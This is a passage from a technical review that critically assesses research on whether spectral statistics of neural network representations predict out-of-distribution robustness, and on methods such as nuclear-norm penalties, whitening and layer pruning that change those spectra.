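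The pooled figure of 0.245 is also hard to interpret because each group of models was tested on its own shift, or on one shared with a few similar groups. Vision models were tested on images with strong Gaussian noise, GPT-style models on a harder set of sentence pairs, and speech models on recognising the speaker's gender in a new collection of recordings. A ten-point loss on noisy photographs is not comparable to a ten-point loss on protein data, so even a perfect measure of robustness could give a weak correlation in the pool. This experiment can't show whether the pooled correlation is weak because spectra mean different things in different groups or because the tests differ.

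Parameter count, the baseline, predicts the gap at least as well as the spectral statistic in six groups. Among supervised vision transformers, its correlation with the gap is −0.95, compared with 0.71 for the spectral statistic. Bae and colleagues still count that group as a win for the spectrum, arguing that larger models should have had larger gaps. But someone choosing among these transformers for robustness would do better to pick the largest one than to rely on the spectral statistic.

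Average stable rank, a simpler statistic, did reasonably well, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.724 across all groups, although this too ignores the sign. If we use the final list for the protein encoders, the correlations for stable rank and parameter count have the same sign in 14 of the 15 groups, all except the protein encoders. In all five groups of vision models, higher stable rank and larger size both go with a smaller gap, whereas in most of the other groups both go with a larger one. Stable rank may therefore be a proxy for size much of the time.

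### Three forecasts

The best safeguard against selection is to predict results in advance. Bae and colleagues recorded a statistic and its expected direction for three new sets of models before testing them, and the direction was right each time.

Two of these tests compared only two models each, and predicting that the larger model is more robust would have been right both times. The 350-million-parameter version of AMPLIFY, a protein model, lost 13 points of accuracy, while the 120-million version lost 27. The larger version of Evo2, a DNA model, predicted the DNA of other species well, while the smaller one was near chance. When the method placed the larger AMPLIFY model among the existing protein models, it also labelled that model as fragile, although it was the most robust of them all. Bae and colleagues attribute the error to architectural details that their grouping ignores, which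 suggests that even 15 groups may be too few.

The third test, on 11 models of EEG recordings, is more informative. The correlation was 0.82 in the predicted direction, and it also held separately in two types of architecture. However, none of the original 15 groups used the statistic, a ratio of noise to features in the weights, so it's unclear how they could have determined it. The 11 models also exclude LUNA-base, which contradicted the forecast.

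Coin tosses would get all three forecasts right one time in eight. The forecasts are a good start and stronger evidence than the in-sample correlations, but they don't show that the method predicts better than parameter count. Bae and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by truncating representations and repairing layers, which tests whether changing a spectrum narrows the gap, not whether a spectrum predicts it.

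### The same test for every model

Arputharaj and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether pooling matters. They measured 260 vision models and trained the same kind of linear readout for every model on the same datasets, so differences between tasks can't explain a weak pooled correlation. They also kept the sign. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Measure | All models | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | Vision transformers |
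|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| RankMe divided by layer width | −0.14 | 0.27 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.06 | −0.56 |

RankMe is a much better guide within an architecture than across architectures. This pattern held on the other datasets, with a statistically significant positive correlation in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these measures to rank different architectures together. This finding supports Bae and colleagues' central claim better than their own experiment does.

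But the strong correlations may again reflect model size, since larger models in a family usually have wider layers. Dividing by width makes the correlation weak or negative in all four families, although this division overcorrects for some spectra.

Intrinsic dimension was the most dependable measure across the whole collection. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on all six main datasets, and this correlation held on five of them after controlling for parameter count, but it was close to zero for ResNets on CIFAR-100. RankMe and intrinsic dimension have opposite relations to accuracy here, which can happen when the cloud of representations is curved.

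How well stable rank predicts accuracy also depends on the training method. For models trained without labels, the correlation was positive on all six datasets, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89. For supervised models, it was significantly positive on only two and significantly negative on satellite images. There was also no evidence that a decay exponent of 1 is optimal. Among models with exponents below 1, those closer to 1 tended to do worse on CIFAR-100, with a correlation of −0.54.

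All of these correlations are with probe accuracy, not with the accuracy that a finished classifier loses under a shift.

### Predictors that see the new data

Predicting out-of-distribution performance remains difficult even with unlabelled examples of the shifted data. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues used ten algorithms to rank 1,444 trained models, nearly all of them for images. Earlier studies often reported correlations above 0.95, but for models with the same architecture. Yu and colleagues ranked models with different architectures together, as a user would have to.

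The table shows three of the algorithms. One counts how many images a model classifies with confidence above a threshold, another uses how often models agree with each other, and the third measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the representation:

| Shifted data | Confidence | Agreement | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
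| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
| Hardest group in Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Spurious correlations are a particular problem because a network that associates blond hair with women will misclassify blond men with great confidence, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. To check whether small subgroups were themselves the problem, Yu and colleagues ranked models on single classes of a dataset without strong spurious correlations. Five algorithms then averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the class.

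These results also show how much freedom in choosing the predictor can raise the correlation. The confidence method, with its sign fixed, has the highest mean correlation of the ten methods, 0.68 over the 29 datasets. Choosing the best method for each dataset after seeing the results, and ignoring the sign, would raise the mean to 0.87. One method had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, which Yu and colleagues rightly count as a failure, but it would be a strong success under the scoring that produced the 0.824 for weight spectra.

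### What a fair test needs

A fair test would evaluate every model on the same shifts and compare models with equal ID accuracy. Nearly equal accuracy may not be enough, because on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, OOD accuracy rises by about 1.7 points for each point of ID accuracy. Models that differ by half a point before the shift should therefore differ by more than 0.8 points after it. If there are too few close matches, researchers can subtract the OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy and compare the remainders.

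They would then add parameter count, layer width, amount of training data and training time to the prediction, and measure how much the spectrum improves it. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for small language models and found almost no improvement. Chou and colleagues came closest to doing this for images, by comparing networks with the same architecture and similar ID accuracy, but the strong correlations they found were for new classes.

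The test should also hold out entire model families. Leaving out one GPT-2 model while keeping the others makes prediction too easy. A study could instead choose its measure on ResNets and vision transformers and test it on ConvNeXt and Swin models. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 independent models, and closely related checkpoints are not independent. Arputharaj and colleagues accounted for this dependence by resampling clusters of related models instead of single models.

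Researchers would have to fix the measure before seeing any OOD results, including the formula, the layer, the number of images, whether to subtract the mean, and whether a high value should predict better or worse robustness. They would also have to fix the list of models in advance and keep any that break the pattern.

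## Changing the spectrum to improve robustness

Even if a spectral measure passed such a test, the property it measures could be a by-product of good training rather than a cause of robustness. Researchers can check this by changing the spectrum and measuring accuracy on shifted data. Some have concentrated the variance in fewer directions and others have spread it over more, and both report gains.

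### Penalising the sum of singular values

Gradient descent can't lower the rank of a matrix directly, because rank jumps from one whole number to the next. The usual substitute is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, added it to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i(F)$$

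Here $F$ holds the last-layer representations of a batch of images, one per row, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty pulls equally hard on every singular value, whatever its size. Suppose training would otherwise settle on singular values of 5 and 0.5, and moving either one costs half the squared distance. A nuclear-norm penalty of strength 1 changes them to 4 and 0, which removes the weaker direction. A penalty of half the sum of their squares would change them to 2.5 and 0.25, which leaves the effective dimension as it was. (A network can also reduce the nuclear norm by shrinking all its representations and enlarging the readout weights, and this doesn't change the effective dimension either.)

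Shi and colleagues expect the removed directions to be mostly spurious because they assume that spurious features are less strongly related to the label than signal features. In their linear model, a signal feature always has the same sign as the label. In an example with 100 signal features and 626 spurious features that have the right sign 90% of the time, a classifier trained with strong enough weight decay uses all the features, and each spurious weight is at least 53% as large as a signal weight. If the spurious correlations then reverse, the signal features add 50 times the signal weight to the average score, while the spurious features subtract at least 133 times that weight. By the theorem, OOD accuracy is then below 0.005%. A classifier limited to 100 features or fewer would use only signal features and make no errors.

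The theorem applies to a direct limit on the number of features, which the nuclear norm only approximates. That limit must also be no higher than the number of signal features, which nobody knows in advance for real data. If the shortcut predicted the training labels better than the signal did, the same limit would keep the shortcut.

For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on DomainBed, a collection of datasets that each contain several kinds of image, or domains. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out:

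| Dataset | OOD accuracy, ordinary training | OOD accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in four places) | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 40.9% | 43.4% |

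These gains average 1.7 points and are in OOD accuracy itself, which makes them more convincing than a narrower gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy would be. However, the figures for ordinary training come from earlier publications, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the improvement. The largest gain is on Terra Incognita, where the baseline has a standard error of 1.8 points. The penalty also improved SWAD, a stronger method that averages a network's weights over part of its training, by 0.9 points on average.

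As Shi and colleagues increased the penalty, the stable rank of the OOD representations fell steadily, while OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. They suggest that a mild penalty removes environmental features (their term for spurious ones, such as background or image style) and that a strong one starts to remove useful features too. The accuracy curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which features were lost. A mild penalty might also help by reducing the noise that the readout fits.

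### Features that are roughly stable

Strictly dividing features into signal and spurious may discard useful ones. *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* (Zhong, Pan and Lei, 2024) lets the true weight on each feature vary across domains. The weight of an *invariant* feature is almost the same in every domain. The weight of an *approximately shared* feature varies around a non-zero average, and that of an *environmental* feature varies widely around zero.

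A feature can be well worth keeping even if its weight varies across domains. Suppose a feature has variance 1, and its true weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 across domains. A readout learns the weight exactly in one domain and is then used in another. If the average weight is 1, using the feature gives an expected squared error of 0.5, and dropping it gives 1.25. If the average weight is 0, using it still gives 0.5, but dropping it gives only 0.25.

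Zhong and colleagues also tested the nuclear-norm penalty, at two strengths:

| Dataset | No penalty | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 70.4% | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| PACS | 85.2% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.9% | 34.6% | 48.6% |
| VLCS | 78.6% | 47.3% | 80.0% |

On the last two datasets, the weaker penalty did far more damage than the stronger one, which doesn't fit a simple rise and fall with penalty strength. Some of the training runs probably failed. At one wildlife camera, OOD accuracy was exactly 21.77% at both strengths, as would happen if the networks assigned every image to the same class. Zhong and colleagues object that the right strength is hard to know in advance and that finding it through repeated training runs is impractical on large datasets.

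Their alternative, ProjectionNet, splits the representation into three parts. One helps predict only the label, another only the domain, and the third, meant to hold the approximately shared features, helps predict both. Adding this third part to the label-only part changed OOD accuracy by less than a point on each of the four datasets and lowered it on two. The argument for approximately shared features is sound, but these results are weak evidence that such features matter much in practice.

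### A narrower gap can hide a loss

Bae and colleagues compressed representations after training. In 1,232 trials on 22 language models, they kept only the leading singular directions of the source representations. With 64 directions, the OOD gap was 24% smaller and the models kept 87.5% of their ID accuracy.

This could easily be a loss. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy has a gap of 20 points. After the same proportional changes, its ID accuracy would be 70% and its gap about 15 points, leaving OOD accuracy at about 55%. In general, the new OOD accuracy would be

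$$0.115\times\text{ID}+0.76\times\text{OOD}$$

which is an improvement only if OOD accuracy started below 48% of ID accuracy.

For models whose OOD accuracy starts near chance, the gap could narrow without any change in OOD accuracy. Other text experiments in the paper use a three-way judgement on sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models, where guessing gives 33%. If the truncation experiment used the same test, losing an eighth of ID accuracy would by itself narrow the gap by 24% for a model with 70% ID accuracy and chance-level OOD accuracy.

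The paper gives no absolute OOD accuracy for the truncated models. The closest figures, in an appendix, come from a different test in which Bae and colleagues compressed layers selected by their spectra in 13 language models. On average, OOD accuracy rose by 0.8 points and ID accuracy fell by 30.8. Compressing random layers raised OOD accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered ID accuracy by 33.0. Selecting layers by their spectra therefore did better on both measures, but few users would accept either trade. A model whose ID accuracy fell from 80% to 49% while its OOD accuracy rose from 35% to 36% would have a 70% smaller gap between the two but be much worse overall.

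Bae and colleagues also tried to repair models by changing the weights of the four layers that their spectral statistic marked as most fragile. In GPT-2-large, this narrowed the gap by 34.8 points, compared with 9.8 for random layers and 4.6 for the layers marked as least fragile. Repairing the layers marked as most fragile worked better than repairing random ones in nine of ten language models. In a protein model, however, repairing the layers marked as least fragile narrowed the gap more than repairing random ones.

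Another experiment suggests that damage alone may narrow the gap. In two pairs of models, copying four layers from the robust model into the fragile one narrowed the gap by 19 and 22 points, but copying layers in the opposite direction also narrowed it, by 13 and 23 points. If the improvement depended on robust layers, layers from the fragile model should have made the robust one worse.

The repairs also contradict the proposed mechanism, in which a lower stable rank produces a smaller gap. Bae and colleagues measured the stable rank of the representations before and after two repairs. The gap narrowed by 21 points in RoBERTa-base while stable rank nearly doubled, and by 7 points in GPT-2 while stable rank rose by 5%. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the narrower gaps from the loss of ID accuracy.

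### Spreading the variance

Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, pushed the spectrum the other way. They added two penalties on the covariance matrix $C$ of a layer's $D$ units:

$$\frac1D\sum_i\max\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{ii}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The variance penalty applies to units whose standard deviation is below 1, and the covariance penalty applies to pairs of units that vary together. Two units with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 have a variance penalty of 0, a covariance penalty of 0.81 and a participation ratio of 1.1. Reducing their covariance to 0 removes the covariance penalty and raises the participation ratio to 2. Without the variance penalty, the network could reduce the covariance by shrinking its activations.

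This works against the compression of classes, because the units can't all vary independently unless the images within each class differ too. Zhu and colleagues applied the penalties to every block of the network, not just the last layer.

They trained networks on ImageNet and then fitted linear probes to eight other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 68.0% for ResNet-50, but by only about one point for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and for a vision transformer. For ResNet-50, the gains were largest on fine distinctions that ImageNet labels mostly don't require:

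| New dataset | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| Flowers | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| Car models | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Places | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% |

Chou and colleagues found a similar pattern, with dimension predicting transfer well for flowers and cars but poorly for pets.

In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and then probed it on the 100 classes within them. The penalties raised accuracy from 60.7% to 72.9%, and by 5 to 10 points on five subsets of ImageNet. These results fit the idea that ordinary training discards differences within a class and that a penalty can preserve them.

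It is less certain that decorrelation explains the gain. DeCov, an older method that also penalises covariance, raised ResNet-50's average by only 0.5 points, though Zhu and colleagues took its settings from earlier work and better tuning might have helped. In an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt, their own penalties doubled the variation within classes relative to the distance between them, and raised an estimate of how much information the representation contains about the input from 2.8 to 4.6. Like the loss term that Harun and colleagues used to weaken neural collapse, the method changes training in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to the spectrum alone.

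There is little evidence here about shifts that keep the same classes. Zhu and colleagues report that the penalties made small video models more robust to noise, but they added the noise to the fine-tuning dataset, so the models could adapt to it.

### Balancing features in the readout

*Spectral decoupling* leaves the covariance matrix alone and acts on the scores. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposed it for networks in which a dominant feature stops others from being learned. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores:

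$$\ln(1+e^{-s})+\frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$$

where $s$ is an example's score for the correct class. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the score grows, but this one has a minimum. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best score for every example is about 1.6.

Suppose one feature is always 1 for the positive class, while another is 3 in half of the positive examples and 1 in the rest. For the negative class the signs are reversed. The max-margin classifier gives the two features equal weight, so it fails if the larger feature changes sign after training. With the score penalty, the ideal classifier gives every example in a class the same score, so it must rely entirely on the steady feature. This helps if the steady feature is the signal, but if it is a shortcut, such as uniform grass behind varied cows, the penalty makes the classifier rely on it more.

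*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) applies spectral decoupling to medical images and reports better transfer. One experiment used a version with four adjustable settings tuned directly on the test data, so the result for that version overstates how well it would work in practice.

Newer results are still mixed. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links robustness to networks that are easier to compress, whereas *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) supports spreading the variance across directions. Whitening rescales a representation along its eigenvectors so that every direction has variance 1, which raises the participation ratio to its maximum.

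Whitening can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. In a small example, the signal is 1 or −1 and always equals the label, while a spurious feature is 3 or −3 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the signal a weight of 0.30 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.17. When the two disagree, the spurious feature outweighs the signal and the prediction is wrong. After whitening, the same penalty shrinks every part of the least-squares solution by half. That solution gives the spurious feature no weight, so the signal has an effective weight of 0.5 and every prediction is correct. Whitening also raises the participation ratio from 1.07 to 2.

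The benefit depends on having enough data to find the right solution. In the earlier example, where the fifth of five directions was useless, a ridge penalty of 0.01 reduced the target error to 0.29. If we whiten the representation first, the same penalty leaves the error at about 1.02. Whitening removes ridge regression's protection against low-variance directions, whether they contain signal or noise.

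### Removing layers

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) studied *task-aware pruning*, which deletes whole layers from a model without retraining. At each step, the method deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on validation data from the chosen task. It stops when no deletion helps.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on mathematics. No pruning they tried improved either model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems similar to the training data. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, pruning raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1% for Llama and from 47% to 54% for GPT-OSS. They treat MMLU as OOD, although at one point they also use its mathematics questions as the ID test for GPT-OSS. The Llama model pruned for mathematics also improved on computer science questions, but only from 66% to 68%.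 Much of its gain on mathematics may therefore be specific to the questions used to choose which layers to prune.

To examine the geometry, they trained a small transformer to predict points on a line from earlier points on the same line. The inputs were between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the test. At each layer, they compared the ID covariance with the OOD covariance by calculating

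$$S=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\ln\mu_j\right|$$

where $\mu_j$ is the OOD variance divided by the ID variance along the $j$th direction, after a change of coordinates that makes the ID variance 1 everywhere. If the two covariances match, $S$ is 0. If OOD variance is doubled or halved in every direction, $S$ is 0.69. They also scaled both covariances to the same total variance, so that $S$ reflected only shape and orientation.

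Deleting the first layer lowered $S$ at the end of the network from 0.642 to 0.521 and cut the OOD error by 43%. Most of the mismatch remained, since $S$ between two halves of the ID data was about 0.13. When the researchers deleted each of the 12 layers in turn, the nine deletions that reduced the error were the same nine that reduced the mismatch. These results come from one small model and one shift.

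The researchers had too few samples to repeat the covariance analysis on the large models, which have many more dimensions, so they measured distances between the representations of different tokens. In Llama, pruning brought the distances on MMLU closer to those on MATH500. In a small model with the shift reversed, pruning increased the distances according to the text but reduced them according to the figure caption. It is therefore unclear whether pruning restores the usual geometry or only shrinks the representations.

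To test causation more directly, Sharma and colleagues kept a harmful layer of Llama and added a linear map after it that approximately undid its effect. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, almost as much as when they deleted the layer. Undoing a layer is nearly the same as removing it, so this result adds little evidence that geometry is the cause. Applying such maps to all five deleted layers recovered 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

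The pruning results don't favour high or low dimension. In another test, one layer of a large model made small changes in many directions on mathematics questions, with a stable rank of 33.9. On questions about religion, it greatly amplified a single direction, with a stable rank of 1.02. The weights were the same in both cases, so a statistic computed from the weights alone could not have shown the difference.

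### Which directions each method favours

All these methods change which directions the readout can use or how easily it can use them. The break-even rule for dropping a direction depends on its true weight, which the spectrum doesn't contain, so each method relies on some other clue:

| Method | Directions it favours | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm penalty | Those that reduce the training loss most | A shortcut predicts the training labels better than the signal |
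| Truncation | Those with the most variance | The signal has low variance |
| Variance and covariance penalties | As many as possible | The extra directions are noise and the readout has little data |
| Spectral decoupling | Those with steady values within a class | The shortcut is steadier than the signal |
| Whitening | Those related to the label, whatever their variance | There is too little data to estimate the relation |
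| Task-aware pruning | Those that help on the target task | There are no labelled target examples |

Truncation relies on an especially poor clue for language models, given how little OLMo-2-7B needed its largest directions.

The best choice also depends on how many labelled examples from the new domain there are. Zhong and colleagues found that methods restricted to the more invariant features can do well with few or no such examples, while more diverse representations did better with many.
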